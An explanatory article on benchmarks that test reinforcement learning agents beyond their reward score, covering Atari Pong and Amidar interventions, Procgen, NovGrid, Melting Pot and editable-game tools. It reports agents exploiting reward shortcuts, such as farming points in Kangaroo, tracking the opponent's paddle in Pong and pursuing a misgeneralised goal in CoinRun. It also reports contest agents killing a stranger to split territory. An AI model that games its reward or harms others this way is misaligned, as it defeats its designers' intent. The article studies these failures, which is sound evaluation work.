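# Benchmarks for behavioural properties of reinforcement learning agents beyond reward

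## How reinforcement learning agents are scored, and what the score leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Researchers usually judge an agent by the total reward it collects, usually in the same simulated game it trained in. A smaller body of work tests how agents act in situations that didn't occur in training, what goals they in effect pursue, and whether they do damage that the reward doesn't reflect. These behavioural benchmarks grew out of dissatisfaction, partly on mathematical grounds, with the usual score.

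### Agent, policy and return

In Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, a ball bounces between two paddles, and a side scores a point when the other side misses. The agent moves the right-hand paddle, the computer moves the left-hand one, and the first side to 21 points wins (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*).

The game's *state* at any moment includes the positions of the paddles and the ball, the ball's speed and direction, and the score. The agent receives only an *observation*, the screen image, usually as a stack of the last four frames because a single frame cannot show which way the ball is moving. It then chooses an *action*. Pong has six, which amount to moving up, moving down or staying put, each with or without the fire button. The game then moves to a new state and gives a *reward* of +1 if the opponent has just missed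 the ball, −1 if the agent has, and 0 otherwise.

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The usual notation is π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, with s standing loosely for the observation too. The *return* is the total reward over one episode, here one full game, and the quantity that training tries to raise is its expected value:

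$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R_{t+1}\right]$$

R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t, T is the length of the episode, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The expectation averages over randomness in the game and in the policy. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents generally do better when they train with γ below 1, but researchers then score them with γ equal to 1. With γ equal to 1, the return in Pong is points won minus points lost, so a 21–3 victory gives 18, and the possible values run from −21 to 21.

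### The Arcade Learning Environment

Pong is one of several dozen games in the Arcade Learning Environment. Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling built this platform around an emulator of the Atari 2600 console and described it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). The games vary widely, people find them hard enough to be interesting, and commercial developers wrote them long before anyone could have tuned them to favour a learning method. According to *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rewrite of the games for graphics processors, the platform remains the most-used benchmark in the field.

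Standard practice is to train an agent on one game for 200 million frames (about 38 days of play at normal speed) and report its average score in that same game. Elsewhere in machine learning, testing on the training data would count as a mistake. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, accept that fitting an agent tightly to one game does no harm if nobody will run the agent anywhere else. That defence no longer holds once someone claims that the agent reasons about the game or can generalise from it.

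Raw scores do not compare well across games. Pong stops at 21 and Chopper Command at 999,900, so a plain average over games mostly reflects the games with big numbers, as *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) notes. Hence the *human-normalised score*, which places the agent on a scale from random play (0) to a human reference (100):

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

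Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained Pong agents with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly. The agents averaged 16.4, compared with −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human reference. They therefore beat random play by 37.1 points, while the human reference beats it by 35.3, which gives a normalised score of about 105 per cent, above the human level of 100.

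A human-normalised score depends on which humans serve as the reference. The figure of 14.6 comes from professional game testers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of −15.2 for ordinary people recruited online and given ten to fifteen minutes of practice. Measured against those players, the same PPO agents would score roughly 670 per cent. Scaling by random play alone does not help much. *The Arcade Learning Environment* had already shown that it sends scores for Freeway into the thousands, because random play earns almost nothing in that game. Whatever the reference, the normalised score is only the average return, shifted and rescaled, so it cannot contain any information about an agent's behaviour that the average return lacks.

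### Why equal returns can hide different policies

For γ equal to 1, the expected return can take another form:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s} d_{\pi}(s) \sum_{a} \pi(a|s)\, r(s,a)$$

Here r(s,a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, and d_π(s) is the average number of times per episode that an agent following π from the usual start visits s. The weights d_π depend on the policy being tested. Where d_π(s) is zero, the policy's choice in s does not affect the sum. So if two policies agree in every state that the first one visits, they produce the same games with the same probabilities and earn the same return, even if they disagree everywhere else. With six actions and ten unvisited states, there are 6¹⁰ ways to assign one fixed action to each unvisited state, which gives more than 60 million policies with the same return.

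Unlike a lookup table, a neural network can generalise, so an agent's sensible choices in familiar states may often carry over to unfamiliar ones. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the return in the training game is not evidence either way, because it would be the same in both cases.

Even in the states an agent visits, the sum of rewards does not distinguish between behaviours that an observer would want to tell apart. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what human players would consider the point of the game. In Kangaroo, for example, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents with fairly high scores did not complete the level.

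A more extreme case is an algorithm called the Brute. The original platform was deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always led to the same game. The Brute exploits this by searching through action sequences and replaying the best one found so far, without needing to react to the screen. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points after 50 million frames, against 3,501 for DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the value of each action from the image. A memorised sequence therefore scored higher than a policy that responds to the screen. Machado and colleagues then introduced *sticky actions*, in which the emulator has a 0.25 probability at each step of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

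### Pong and the opponent's paddle

Sticky actions became part of the recommended protocol and rule out pure memorisation, but they do not prevent a subtler shortcut in Pong. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height closely follows the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by tracking either the ball or the opponent's paddle, with practically the same result. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle is, if anything, the steadier guide.

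The discovery came from an agent whose decisions pass through named quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and end in a decision tree that a person can read. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To find out whether ordinary networks did something similar, the researchers used interventions, which are deliberate changes to the game that test how behaviour responds. In one, the opponent was invisible but kept playing. Both the tree-based agents and the ordinary deep networks dropped to about the level of random play.

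A second version freezes the opponent's paddle while the ball travels towards the agent. The software keeps overwriting the paddle's height in the console's memory with its previous value until the agent hits the ball back. In the 2025 study, Delfosse and colleagues report that DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15.

Each intervention covers a weakness in the other. A screen with no left-hand paddle never appeared in training, and the network might fail on any sufficiently strange picture. Freezing the opponent keeps every object in view and breaks only the link between paddle and ball. The game is still playable with the opponent hidden. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs of the tree-based agents and retrained them from scratch, the new agents could play both versions. In ordinary Pong they averaged 17.5, against 17.2 for the agents whose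 inputs included the opponent's paddle, a difference far smaller than the spread between runs. Although the two groups score almost equally in ordinary Pong, only the retrained agents can play when the opponent is hidden.

Not every method learns the shortcut. IMPALA, which learns from many games run in parallel, scored only 9 in ordinary Pong but still scored 6 against the frozen opponent. Ranking the three methods by their return in the training game would have put IMPALA last.

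The earlier *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports that agents trained in a home-made Pong against an opponent that always tracked the ball did no better than random moves against a person or an opponent that tracked it only part of the time. The suggested explanation was again that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle, but a new opponent also returns the ball differently, so the test could not settle the cause. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes another dependence on the opponent. After a few million steps, the agent perfects a "kill shot" into the upper or lower part of the screen, which the built-in opponent cannot return. This is a real skill against that opponent, but how much of it is skill at Pong in general cannot be determined from the return.

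Importance maps can miss such problems because they mark the parts of the image that most affect a network's output but don't show how those parts affect it. For the Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. But the same map would fit both an agent that follows the ball and checks the opponent's position to aim its shot, and an agent that reads the ball's height off the opponent's paddle. Telling these agents apart required changing the game.

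### Behavioural properties

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single expected value gives little insight into an agent's underlying behaviour. An evaluator can instead test for specific behaviours. A *behavioural property* is a feature of what an agent does that someone can check separately from its return, such as avoiding enemies or keeping its paddle level with the ball. One of Foley and colleagues' "behavioral requirements" for the brick-breaking game Breakout is that the agent should hit the ball whatever the ball's starting angle. The definition of a property has to include the states it covers. For example, the DQN agent returns the ball well enough in ordinary Pong, but mostly fails to when the opponent freezes.

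Such properties bear on three separate questions. The first is whether the agent's skill survives novelty. DQN's skill at Pong largely does not survive when the opponent is frozen. The second is which goal the agent pursues. An agent can stay fully competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. For example, agents trained on levels where a coin was always at the end still went to the end, past the coin, after researchers moved it. The third is what else the agent does on the way to its goal. It may reach the intended goal and collect full reward while breaking things that the reward does not account for. Lost skill and a wrong goal can both lower the return in a new situation, for different reasons, but unrewarded damage need not lower it.

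Many behavioural benchmarks still measure return. *JAXtari* follows a typical protocol. It trains the agent only on the original game, runs it on modified versions without further training (*zero-shot* evaluation), and reports both the returns and the change between them. Unlike in ordinary scoring, the researcher chooses the states in which to measure return and compares the result with a prediction. In Pong with the frozen opponent, a player who follows the ball should do at least as well as before, and the people in the 2025 study improved slightly, from −15.2 to −12.2. A player who follows the paddle should lose nearly every point. DQN's −15, equivalent to losing 21–6, is close to this second prediction but still above random play at −20.6. DQN may score above random because the ball has some influence on its choices, or just because a motionless opponent misses more often.

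A fall in return is hard to interpret without a prediction. Delfosse and colleagues caution in *JAXtari* that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes comparison with the original game ambiguous. If a variation makes the game harder, even an agent that behaves correctly will score lower.

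## Kinds of novel state, and an experiment in Amidar

To test an agent in a new situation, a researcher first has to decide what counts as new. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the standard method is to set aside part of the data before training and use the program's accuracy on that part to measure how well it generalises. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this method does not carry over simply to reinforcement learning. They instead proposed a way of dividing up game states and tested it on agents playing the Atari game Amidar.

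### Why a held-out test set does not carry over

A reinforcement learning agent's policy determines what data it gathers, whereas a collection of labelled photographs is the same whichever program trains on it. If an agent settled early on in one corner of a maze, and a researcher withheld a tenth of its recorded moves from training to test it on later, the withheld moves would come from the same corner as the training moves. The agent could pass the test without having learned anything about the rest of the maze. Witty and colleagues object that such a procedure measures only how well an agent uses the data it has, and ignores the effect of exploration.

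An evaluator also may not know which states an agent has already seen. Someone who rents a trained agent from a company, for example, may have a copy of the game but no record of the training. Witty and colleagues therefore classify a state by whether this agent, or any agent, could reach it, which requires only the game and the finished policy.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

An *on-policy state* is one that the agent reaches, with more than a very small probability, when it follows its own policy from the usual start. An *off-policy state* is one that some policy could reach from that start but this agent's policy does not. An *unreachable state* is a valid state of the game that no policy can reach from the usual start. A state is valid if the game's rules determine what happens next. A screen of random pixels doesn't correspond to any state of Pong, so there is no reason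 to expect a Pong agent to handle it.

Whether a state is off-policy depends on the agent, so two agents tested on off-policy states may face quite different positions. Unreachable states depend only on the game and its starting positions, so an evaluator can use the same ones for every agent and be sure that no agent met them in ordinary training.

Witty and colleagues then set two conditions for doing well in a state. The agent's estimates must be accurate, and its play must be close to the best possible. For an agent such as DQN, the conditions are

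$$|\hat{q}(s,a) - q_{\pi}(s,a)| < \delta \quad \text{and} \quad q^{*}(s,a) - q_{\pi}(s,a) < \beta$$

Here q̂(s,a) is the return that the agent's network predicts after action a in state s. q_π(s,a) is the average return the agent would get if it took that action and then followed its own policy, and q*(s,a) is the average return if it played perfectly from then on. The tolerances δ and β are small positive numbers. An agent can meet one condition and not the other. It may play perfectly while its network predicts returns that are far too high, or its network may correctly predict a heavy defeat in a game that the agent could win by playing better.

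*Interpolation* means that both conditions hold for every action in every off-policy state, and *extrapolation* that they hold for every action in every unreachable state. *Repetition* is the corresponding requirement for on-policy states. There Witty and colleagues state the conditions for the value of the state, v(s), the expected return from s onwards:

$$|\hat{v}(s) - v_{\pi}(s)| < \delta \quad \text{and} \quad v^{*}(s) - v_{\pi}(s) < \beta$$

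No experiment can check every state, so evaluators sample them. Scoring an agent in the game it trained on, as in the standard Atari protocol, tests only repetition, which Witty and colleagues consider the weakest of the three abilities.

Their illustration is a small grid. The agent always starts from the same square and can move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. It earns a reward of 1 at the goal. Because every move takes it one column to the right, it can never visit the upper left corner, the lower left corner or a pocket just past a wall. It could still reach the goal if it were started in the upper left corner.

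Now suppose that the agent keeps its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each square and move, and that all entries start at zero. If it explores enough during training, it visits every reachable square many times, including those the finished policy avoids, and the entries for those squares converge on the correct values. The agent therefore satisfies repetition and interpolation to any tolerance, because it has memorised all the answers. But no experience ever updates the entries for the upper left corner, so they stay at zero, although an agent starting there could still earn the reward. The table therefore fails the test of extrapolation. Most people would agree that it should, because a table has no means of applying what the agent learned in one square to another. Good play in off-policy states is thus weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, at least when the evaluator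 does not know where the agent went in training.

### Putting an agent where it would not go

An evaluator can put an agent in an off-policy state by letting another policy take control for a while. Witty and colleagues describe three ways to do this. First, the agent can play normally, take some random actions, and then resume. Sticky actions, the repeated moves in the revised Atari protocol, work on the same principle. Second, the agent can start from a position that a person reached, called a *human start*. People often play out of curiosity or for fun, so they may wander into places that a reward-seeking agent would skip. Third, the agent can take over partway through another agent's game. This needs no human players, but the evaluator has to check that the two agents behave differently, because otherwise the position will be familiar.

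Creating an unreachable state requires changing the game itself. Witty and colleagues change the *latent state*, the underlying facts, such as positions and speeds, from which the game draws the screen. One kind of intervention adds or removes an entity, such as an enemy. The other changes a parameter of an existing entity, such as its position. Both differ from adversarial attacks in image recognition, which alter pixels to mislead the network, because an intervention really does put the game in a different state, and the screen shows that state accurately.

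Interventions also make failures easier to explain. A position from a human game differs from the agent's usual positions in many ways, so if the agent plays badly there, the cause is unclear. With an intervention, the evaluator can change one thing and keep the rest the same.

### The Amidar experiment

In Amidar, the player walks along a lattice of lines and earns reward the first time they cross each segment. Five enemies patrol the same lattice, and touching one ends the episode. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version, Intervenidar, in which a researcher can edit the board before or during play. The board has 88 segments, and by default the enemies follow a fixed timetable, whatever the player does. Toybox and JAXtari later offered editable versions of more games.

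The researchers trained the main agent, a deep Q-network with the most advanced refinements of the time, for about 50 million actions, until its training reward levelled off. They compared it with copies saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions, three smaller networks, and agents that began every training episode with 30 or 50 random actions.

For off-policy states, they intervened at nine points in a game, from 100 to 900 steps in. Four people played 30 games each to provide the human starts. For the takeovers, five of the trained agents supplied positions for one another. In the random-action tests, the agent took 10 or 20 random actions before resuming. For unreachable states, they made one of five changes to the game before it began. They also trained another agent on each changed game, as a reference for how much reward was available.

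| Change before the game begins | Kind of intervention | Reward of the agent trained on this change, as % of the main agent's normal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | Added entity | 94 |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | Changed parameter | 74 |
| Remove one to four enemies | Removed entity | 14 |
| Fill in one to four segments | Changed parameter | 77 |
| Start the player in a random safe place | Changed parameter | 90 |

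The researchers recorded two quantities, which correspond to the two conditions above. The total accumulated reward measures how well the agent plays. The value-estimate error, v̂(s) − v_π(s), measures how far the network's prediction is above or below the return the agent later receives. Reward alone can mislead, because even a perfect player receives nothing in a hopeless position. An agent with accurate estimates would predict a return near zero there.

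Filling in segments and moving the start harmed performance the most. The agent mostly stood still, and often failed to complete a single segment before the episode ended. In the example that opens the paper, filling one segment cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten, even though the board was, if anything, slightly closer to completion. Adding a segment, moving an enemy and removing enemies did less harm, as did the off-policy tests. In the off-policy tests, episodes lasted longer and the estimates were more accurate.

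In the normal game, the network's errors were small and split about evenly between overestimates and underestimates. In off-policy and unreachable states it always overestimated, and the conditions with the largest overestimates also had the lowest rewards. The researchers also measured how far the activity in the network's last layer was from its activity in training states. The distance was greatest with filled segments and moved starts, where play was worst. The researchers took this to mean that the network failed to recognise the new states, rather than confusing them with familiar ones.

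Training with 50 random actions at the start of each episode helped more than any other change. The resulting agent earned nearly twice the total reward from human starts and after the interventions, and it beat the main agent in every condition. Random actions lead only to reachable states, so the agent did not improve by practising the test positions. Smaller networks helped somewhat, especially one with half as many units in its fully connected layers. Longer training raised the score in the normal game but slightly lowered it in the other conditions.

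The agents with more varied training, which had coped best with edited boards, did not consistently do best when retrained against enemies that followed a different rule. In this separate test, the researchers froze the layers that process the image and retrained the rest for 25 million steps.

### What the 14 per cent implies

A low reward could mean that the agent plays badly or that the new position offers little to earn, and the reference agents were included to distinguish between the two. For moved starts, an agent trained on random starts earned 90 per cent of the normal reward, so the reward was available and the main agent failed to get it. The 77 per cent for filled segments supports the same conclusion.

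The figure for removed enemies is odd, because removing enemies takes away dangers but leaves every segment in place. The game is deterministic and the enemies move on a fixed schedule, so an agent that exactly repeated a route that was safe with five enemies would complete the same segments with four, or with one. Unless much of the main agent's score came from the enemies themselves, about 100 per cent of the main agent's normal reward must have been available. The agent trained on this condition earned 14 per cent, so its training must have gone wrong. Witty and colleagues do not explain the result, and they trained only one reference agent for each condition, so readers cannot tell whether this was an unlucky run or a problem that would recur.

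A reference agent's score is therefore only a lower bound on the attainable reward. If an evaluator divided other agents' scores by this reference agent's score, an agent that kept only 14 per cent of its normal reward would appear to play perfectly. Here the timetable supplies a better reference, but in most games nobody can work out by reasoning alone what a good player would earn.

The experiment covered one game and one family of networks from 2018, so it is weak evidence about how a current agent would play Amidar. Witty and colleagues did not claim that the weakness was inherent in reinforcement learning. They cited earlier work in which agents with a suitable representation of objects extrapolated well under similar conditions, but doubted that anyone had shown the same for agents that learn from pixels.

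### New levels from the same generator

The most widely used way to create novelty is to train an agent on some levels of a game and test it on others, which is simpler than editing a board. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt with the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games in *Gotta Learn Fast*, where they complained that reinforcement learning research tends to "train on the test set". They held out 11 of 58 levels, though they allowed the agent a million further steps of learning on each of those. PPO agents that had first practised on the training levels averaged 3,128 points on the held-out ones, compared with 1,489 for PPO agents without that practice and 7,438 for people.

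Hand-made levels are scarce, and agents struggled to learn anything general from the few there were. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) solved this shortage with Procgen, a set of 16 small games. A program generates the levels, varying the layout, graphics and placement of objects, and the researchers believe that a player can complete more than 99 per cent of the levels in each game. They recommend training on 500 levels at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one, then testing on unseen levels without further training. The *generalisation gap* is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the unseen levels. The 200-level version is still in use, for example in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

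Withholding levels from training provides something like the held-out set of supervised learning. Within a level, the agent's policy still determines which states it sees, but no policy can take it from a training level to a withheld one. So every state in a withheld level is, strictly speaking, unreachable in Witty and colleagues' sense. These states are less novel than "unreachable" suggests, because the same program generated both sets of levels.

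Even so, Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and in some games the agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test performance. They also imitated Atari by making agents play the same sequence of levels in every episode. The agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

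A generalization gap is hard to interpret on its own. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) shows this by measuring how random play scores on the same levels. In Heist, which gives 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise, PPO agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones. Random play averaged 3.15 on the unseen levels, so there is no sign that any of the agents' skill carried over. Without that comparison, the agents' 3.00 would look like partial success. A small gap can also mislead, because an agent that plays badly on all levels has one too.

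The result can even depend on whether the evaluator draws actions at random according to the policy's probabilities or always takes the likeliest one. In Miner, after 8 million steps of training, Keshari's agents averaged 5.93 on unseen levels with the first method and 0.60 with the second, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari did not isolate the cause, but an agent that always takes the likeliest action may get stuck repeating a failed move. Of eleven published Procgen codebases that test on unseen levels, all draw actions at random for agents of this type, but nine do so without an explicit choice at the point of evaluation. Keshari's agents were weakly trained and scored well below standard Procgen results, but the ambiguity over how to pick actions also applies to stronger agents.

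Procgen can show whether an agent's skill extends to new levels of the kind it trained on. It does not work well for finding out why an agent fails, because a new level changes the layout, graphics and positions together. It also cannot expose a habit that works on every level the generator makes. CoinRun, the source of the coin example in the previous section, is one of Procgen's 16 games. As long as its generator always puts the coin at the end of the level, new levels cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks the end.

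### Rules that change after training

Witty and colleagues exclude rule changes from their scheme because they can alter which policy is best. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for such changes. It builds on MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds with doors, keys and lava, and switches to new rules partway through training, without warning. Some of its eleven ready-made changes affect objects; for example, a different key opens the door. Others affect actions, such as making one command move the agent two squares instead of one.

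Balloch and colleagues also classify changes by how they affect the length of the best solution. A *barrier* makes it longer, for instance when the door now needs two keys. A *shortcut* makes it shorter, for instance when the door no longer needs a key. A *delta* leaves it the same, for instance when the blue key replaces the yellow one.

Their demonstration used a delta. On a six-by-six grid with two keys and one door, a PPO agent trained for 500,000 steps, and then the other key became the right one. The researchers took four measurements:

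- *Resilience* is the old policy's reward under the new rules, before any further learning, minus that of a random agent. It was 0.0531, and the random agent earned nothing.
- *One-shot adaptive performance* is the reward after a single episode under the new rules, here 0.22.
- *Adaptive efficiency* is the number of steps before performance levels off again, about 300,000.
- *Asymptotic adaptive performance* is the final level above random play, about 0.8.

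The low resilience is not a fault in the way that standing still in Amidar was. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out in a later account of the benchmark that the agent cannot see that the rules have changed and has to discover it by experience. No policy could reliably fetch the right key on the first try, though one that tried the other key after a failure would lose only a few steps. The recovery time is more telling, because the agent took 300,000 steps, more than half as many as in its original training, to recover from a swap of two keys.

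NovGrid is therefore mainly a test of relearning. It can still miss a failure to relearn when a change opens a shortcut, because the agent's return need not fall. If lava becomes safe to walk on, an agent that learned to avoid it may never discover this and will keep taking the longer route for the same reward. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the agent's route with the best one now available.

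The benchmark also keeps the reward fixed, so it doesn't test how an agent responds to a new goal. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a suite of 6,000 simulated buildings, where the agent controls heating and ventilation. One group of tests changes only the goal, such as the target temperatures or the weight on saving energy. Others change the physics of the building or the equipment the agent controls.

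### Unfamiliar partners

In a game with several players, each player is part of the others' environment. A new partner can change the consequences of an action much as a new rule does, even if the board looks the same. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses this to create tests by training new players for existing games, which takes less work than designing new games.

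In Melting Pot, agents can train on a game without limit, but only with one another. The researchers then place them, without further learning, among *background players* they have never met. Some of these have specific habits. In Clean Up, for example, where berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river, one background player cleans only when others do. The score is the average return of the agents under test. These agents may be in the majority or the minority, and in the minority they often have to adapt to the background players' conventions. Another type of test fills every place with copies of a single agent, to see what happens when every player behaves alike. The first version had 21 games and about 85 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 games and 250 scenarios.

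Training scores predicted performance on these tests poorly. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents for their own reward and others, which they called prosocial, for the whole group's reward. In Stag Hunt, cooperation brings the highest reward but is risky if the partner does not cooperate. Two of the three prosocial types scored about as well as their selfish counterparts among their training partners, but came closer to random play among strangers. They had learned only to cooperate, so players who did not could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

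Leibo and colleagues also needed reference agents, and had the same difficulty as in Amidar. To estimate the best possible score, they trained an agent, the *exploiter*, directly on each test scenario. In some scenarios, agents that had never trained on the test scored higher. Strong opponents sometimes made it hard for the exploiter to learn anything, and in Clean Up its selfishness lowered its score.

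Melting Pot is designed to test how agents respond to new players, not new surroundings. Its main score is also a doubtful measure of cooperation, as a public contest in 2023 showed. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 8 of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline on 51 unseen scenarios. The winning entry used hand-written rules for each of the four games, including a way of telling teammates from strangers. Teams with high scores often left the background players with low returns. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then divided the territory between them. This did not lower their score, which counted only the team's own returns.

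A reanalysis by Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Beyond the high score*, suggests something similar. They estimated how well each entry did in scenarios that called for a particular social ability, such as reciprocity, and in scenarios that called for none. The high scorers stood out mainly in scenarios that called for none, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The estimates are rough because they use yes-or-no labels for each scenario and some abilities rarely came up. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a successor contest for language-model agents, which had to find opportunities for mutual gain with a range of partners in a text-based simulation.

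## Building games whose states can be edited

The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard Atari platform, gives researchers no easy way to move one enemy and let the game resume. It runs the original games as binary files, the machine code that the console read from a cartridge, and the source code is not available. A researcher gets a screen image of 160 by 210 pixels and, optionally, the 128 bytes of the console's memory. The enemy's position is probably somewhere in those bytes, but nothing indicates where, and in some games a single byte combines several facts, such as an object's type and orientation. The difficulty is in editing the state, since the emulator can already save a snapshot of a game and resume from it later.

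Researchers have made game states editable either by rewriting the games, as in Toybox and JAXtari, or by working out what the bytes in memory mean and overwriting them during play, as in HackAtari.

### Toybox

In a second paper titled *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) describe their own versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, written in Rust, a fast programming language. Each game keeps data that normally stays fixed during an episode in a structure called *Config*, and data that may change from one frame to the next in another called *State*. A tester can pause the game at any frame, export the state, edit it and resume from the edited version.

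A tester can change the enemies in Amidar, for example, by exporting the configuration as text, emptying the list of enemies and adding new entries, each with a starting position, a direction and a movement rule. This takes a few lines of Python and no knowledge of Rust. The tester can also query the game during play, for instance to record the player's position at each step. Toybox has the same Python interface as the Atari platform, so existing training code can run on it.

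Rewriting the games also made them faster. On a laptop, Toybox produced 230,000 frames of Breakout per second, compared with 52,000 for the emulator. Much of this advantage disappeared when both ran through Gym, the usual Python interface for training agents. Toybox then produced 7,200 frames per second for Breakout and 5,200 for Space Invaders, compared with 3,400 and 3,900 for the emulator. Toybox's main limitation is coverage, since it has three games and includes only the first level of Space Invaders.

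### HackAtari and the lazy enemy

HackAtari keeps the original games and changes their memory while they run, which requires a map of what each byte does. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) drew up such maps for more than 40 games in *OCAtari*. They had people, random agents and DQN agents play while a simple vision program tracked the objects on the screen by colour, then looked for correlations between the objects' properties and each of the 128 bytes of memory. They also altered bytes one at a time and checked what changed on the screen. A script described in OCAtari's *Alter RAM while playing* lets a user pause the game and type a new value into a chosen memory cell.

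A map of a game's memory makes some edits easy. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic, and memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) turns all the cars black by writing 0 into each of those cells. Writing the same number into every cell that controls the cars' movement makes them travel at the same speed, in columns. HackAtari can make such changes at every step or only when the game resets, and it can also replace the reward.

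The version of Pong in which the opponent freezes, called "lazy enemy", takes more work. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. Writing to cell 50 achieves nothing, because the program never uses the new value and overwrites it at the next step. Writing to cell 21 does move the paddle. But the opponent should freeze only while the ball is travelling towards the agent, so HackAtari has to follow the ball as well. At every step it does the following:

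1. It compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier, which gives the direction of travel.
2. If the ball is moving towards the opponent, it leaves the memory alone and the opponent plays normally.
3. If the ball is moving towards the agent, it writes into cell 21 the height that the paddle had when it hit the ball.

HackAtari began with 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025, Delfosse and colleagues had more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and the edits barely increased the running time. But HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in memory, so it cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions are not stored there. Many of its edits switch something off, such as an enemy or a falling coconut, so most of them make the game easier.

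### JAXtari

JAXtari returns to rewriting games, and covers 45 of them. Delfosse and colleagues programmed the movement, collisions, scoring and endings of each game by hand in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for graphics processors. The whole state of a game is one record with named entries, such as the ball's velocity and the score. A function takes this record and an action, and returns the next record, the observation and the reward. The record also includes the key that determines the game's random events, and a program can edit any entry between steps.

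A tester can change a game at two points. An *internal modification* alters the rules, constants or pictures before JAX compiles the game. A *post-step modification* edits each new state after the game computes it. Delfosse and colleagues illustrate both with a version of Kangaroo that has no monkeys. The internal modification replaces the routine that controls the monkeys with one that does nothing. The post-step modification sets the monkeys' status, positions and timers to zero after every step. The internal version runs faster because the change becomes part of the compiled game. A post-step modification is more convenient for moving an object or ending an episode early because the tester doesn't have to change the game's own rules.

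Access to a game's rules lets JAXtari make edits that HackAtari cannot. It can move Kangaroo's ladders, add a fourth one to each level, or replace the coconuts with fireballs that differ in size as well as appearance. Kangaroo has more than 20 ready-made edits, but at least 18 of the 45 games, including Amidar, had none at release.

JAXtari gains speed by running thousands of copies of a game at once on the same graphics processor as the agent. On a set of 15 games, it ran at least a million steps per second. EnvPool and ALE-VectorEnv, two fast systems that run many emulators in parallel, reached at most 280,000 and 360,000 respectively on a server with 128 processor cores. PPO agents learning from images took 32 minutes on average for 100 million steps. Agents that received a list of objects and positions instead took 8 minutes, because the software could skip drawing the screen. A researcher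 who suspects a shortcut can therefore train new agents, edit the game and test them within a day.

| | Toybox | HackAtari | JAXtari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Rewrites the games in Rust | Overwrites memory in the original games | Rewrites the games in JAX |
| Games | 3 | Over 33 | 45 |
| What a tester can change | Exported settings and state, at any frame | Whatever the console keeps in memory, and the reward | State, rules, pictures and reward |
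| Speed | 1.3 to 2.1 times the emulator's, through Gym | About the same as the emulator's | About 5 times that of fast parallel emulators, with images |
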